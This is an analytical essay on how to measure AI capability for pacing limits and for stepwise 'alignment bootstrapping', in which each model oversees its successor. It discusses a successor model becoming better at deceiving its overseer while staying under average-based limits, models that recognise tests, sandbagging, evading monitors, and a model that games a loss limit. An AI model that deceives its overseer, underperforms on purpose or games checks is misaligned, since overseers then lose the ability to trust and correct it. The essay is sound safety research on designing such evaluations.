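Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favour a limit on loss, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. But they describe ways around it. For example, a model that could never produce the letter Z would meet the limit, because its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it might be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such an obvious trick, but subtler cases could be hard to judge. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods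 without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted.

Other proposals limit what companies do rather than what their models can do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every use of their chips and cap the share that goes to capabilities research, which drops from 66% to 20% in the paper's example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Neither rule requires anyone to measure a skill, but a compulsory wait would give an overseer time to do so.

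### What one number does well, and the failure it permits

A capability index puts models from different years on one scale, even if they never took the same tests. This let Epoch AI compare the pace of progress before and after reasoning models appeared. The best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. An index is also hard to inflate through any one test. In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, a developer who inflates one score by 20 points gains half a point overall.

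The overall number also predicts most individual scores. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) relied on this. It forecast models' Elo scores from their release dates, then used those Elo scores to forecast results on specific agent tests. For the software test SWE-bench Verified, it predicted that at the start of 2026 agents with basic tools and prompts would score 54% and the best agents would score 87%. A score can therefore depend heavily on the set-up, even when the trend in general capability is the same.

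Averaging 40 benchmarks makes an index hard to game because no single score moves it much, but for the same reason the index can be slow to reflect a dangerous gain in one skill. A 40-point jump in deception would raise the average by one point if one of the benchmarks measured deception, and not at all if none did. A successor model could stay under a compute threshold, match its predecessor's loss and follow the index trend exactly, yet be much better at misleading its overseer.

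A limit on overall capability can make a hidden jump in one skill more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A cap on a capability index would similarly give companies reason to put their effort into valuable skills that the index left out.

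### Ability profiles

A profile reports several abilities instead of one. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) developed one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method rates tasks first and models second:

1. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each describing how much a task demands of something, from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven concern basic abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds. Five concern areas of knowledge, and the other two concern how unusual and how long a task is.
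2. A language model used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. The researchers collected 15 models' answers to these questions.
4. For each ability, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, using questions on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half of the time.

The result is a profile of each model's abilities. Because the rubrics fix the levels, adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's profile, whereas it can change a score from factor analysis. The ratings also let researchers predict whether a model will succeed at a task it has never attempted. A model with an ability of 2.5 in modelling other minds will probably fail a task that demands level 4, however good it is at mathematics.

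Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) took their list from psychology instead. *A Definition of AGI* draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places a general factor above a set of broad human abilities. It gives equal weight to ten of them, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and scores each out of ten. GPT-4 got 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 got 57. Mathematics rose from 4 points to the full 10, while the ability to store new long-term memories stayed at zero. The total doesn't show this difference, and the paper warns that a system with a total of 90 could still be badly impaired if it scored zero on storing memories.

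Neither profile has an entry for deception. The 18 rubrics come closer because they cover understanding other minds, and misleading someone requires a good model of what they know. An overseer could use the rubrics to see that this skill had risen sharply, but a model that understands other minds very well may still be bad at keeping a false story consistent.

### Separate thresholds for each danger

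Company safety frameworks already set thresholds skill by skill. OpenAI's 2025 framework has separate ones for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework also covers what it calls instrumental reasoning, with a threshold for models that have enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes three kinds of test. The cheapest compares the model with an earlier one that the developer already considers safe, using benchmarks that correlate strongly with broad capability. If that can't rule out danger, the developer tests for a particular skill that experts think is a bottleneck to causing serious harm. The most expensive test simulates a large part of the harmful activity, for example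 by having novices attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model's help.

The Forum acknowledges that two models can perform similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. It also recommends separately assessing new abilities, such as operating a computer, even if a model's general scores are below the frontier.

These thresholds are mostly absolute, based on what a model could do to the world, but a plan for alignment bootstrapping depends on how capable a successor is relative to its overseer. A model could stay below every published threshold and still be far better at deceiving than its overseer is at detecting deception. A strong overseer could also find it easy to supervise a model that crosses several thresholds.

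### A rule for each step of bootstrapping

A rule based on the gap would let model N+1 take over from model N only if it passed on every oversight-relevant skill. It could work like this:

1. Before training N+1, the company lists the skills and sets a limit for each, such as a gain of one standard deviation over model N.
2. It first tests whether N+1 recognises tests, because a jump in that skill would cast doubt on the other results.
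3. It measures N+1's gain in each remaining skill with several different tests. For detecting deception it sets a minimum instead of a maximum, since N+1 will be the next overseer.
4. It instructs N+1 to mislead model N and records how often N catches it.
5. It permits the step only if every result is within its limit after allowing for measurement error.

Under this rule, a large margin on one skill can't make up for a failure on another. The invented successor that gained two points on average and 40 points in deception would fail, even though it would pass a rule based on averages.

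The fourth step needs fairly few trials if the overseer is good. To be 95% confident that N catches at least 90% of attempts, the company needs to see it catch 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For at least 99%, the same confidence takes 299 in a row. Any miss raises the number of trials needed. The attempts also have to be varied, because catching many versions of one trick is little evidence that N would catch a different one.

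### False alarms and missed skills

The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so noisy tests will block harmless models. Suppose the limit is a gain of one standard deviation and the company has to be 95% sure that the true gain is smaller. If a test has a standard error of 0.3, the measured gain must be below about 0.51. A successor whose true gain is only 0.2 will fail that test about 15% of the time by chance. With ten such tests, it will fail at least one 81% of the time.

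| Standard error of each test | Relative number of questions | Harmless successor fails with 3 skills | With 10 skills | With 20 skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 3% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Longer tests almost eliminate false alarms if the errors are random and independent. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error, and the chance of a false alarm across ten skills drops from 81% to about 0.1%. More questions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing, as when a model's score depends on how the questions are worded.

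Some alarms will be real. With a loading of 0.9 and the other assumptions of the earlier calculation, each skill has a 3% chance of jumping in one small step, so at least one of ten skills will jump in about 26% of steps. Even perfect tests would stop the process about once every four steps. That may be the right outcome, but a company racing its competitors would be under pressure to try again. A successor whose true gain is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. If the company retrains the model between attempts, it may also teach the model to pass the tests without losing the skill.

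Good tests are also scarce. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) needed 16 evaluations to cover just stealth and situational awareness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that even hacking and weapons-related capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. It also objects that the firms being measured would help develop those methods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play.

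Outsiders may also be unable to check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A rule with ten limits would produce far more confidential detail and more results open to several interpretations.

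No list will include a skill that nobody has thought of. Pachocki writes of the capabilities he expects next that "we may not be testing for them today". If ten skills are dangerous and a company tests eight, the chance of at least one unseen jump in the other two is about 6% at each step and about 46% over ten steps. If an ability profile predicts a model's results well in general but the model does much better than predicted on one group of tasks, the model may have a skill that the list lacks.

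### The case for an overall number and a few tests

The company may not need to test a long list of skills. General capability predicts most scores fairly well, and most uneven progress doesn't weaken oversight. For example, an overseer can still do its job if its successor suddenly becomes better at reading charts. If only three skills are critical, the company can test each one at length, and false alarms become rare.

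Kaplan proposes combining a capability index with tests of whether a model can get past the systems monitoring it and an estimate of how much AI has sped up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results. The index also gives some protection against skills that nobody has listed, because if such a skill rises with general capability, an unusually large overall gain is a reason to look for it.

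A realistic test in which the successor tries to deceive its overseer can replace many narrower tests, because successful deception draws on several skills at once. If a jump in any of those skills makes the successor harder to catch, the overseer will catch it less often, even if the company had not listed that skill for testing. The test won't show which skill is responsible, and it can miss a jump if the successor deliberately performs badly, which is known as sandbagging. The company would still need a separate test for sandbagging, and preferably some access to the model's internal workings.

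This case is convincing if the company runs the targeted tests at every step. In the sequence the Frontier Model Forum describes, a general comparison can be enough for models below the frontier, and the company runs more specific tests only if it isn't. This order saves money when the danger comes from broad capability. It would be a mistake for bootstrapping, because the company would skip the deception tests when a small overall gain might be hiding a jump in deception.
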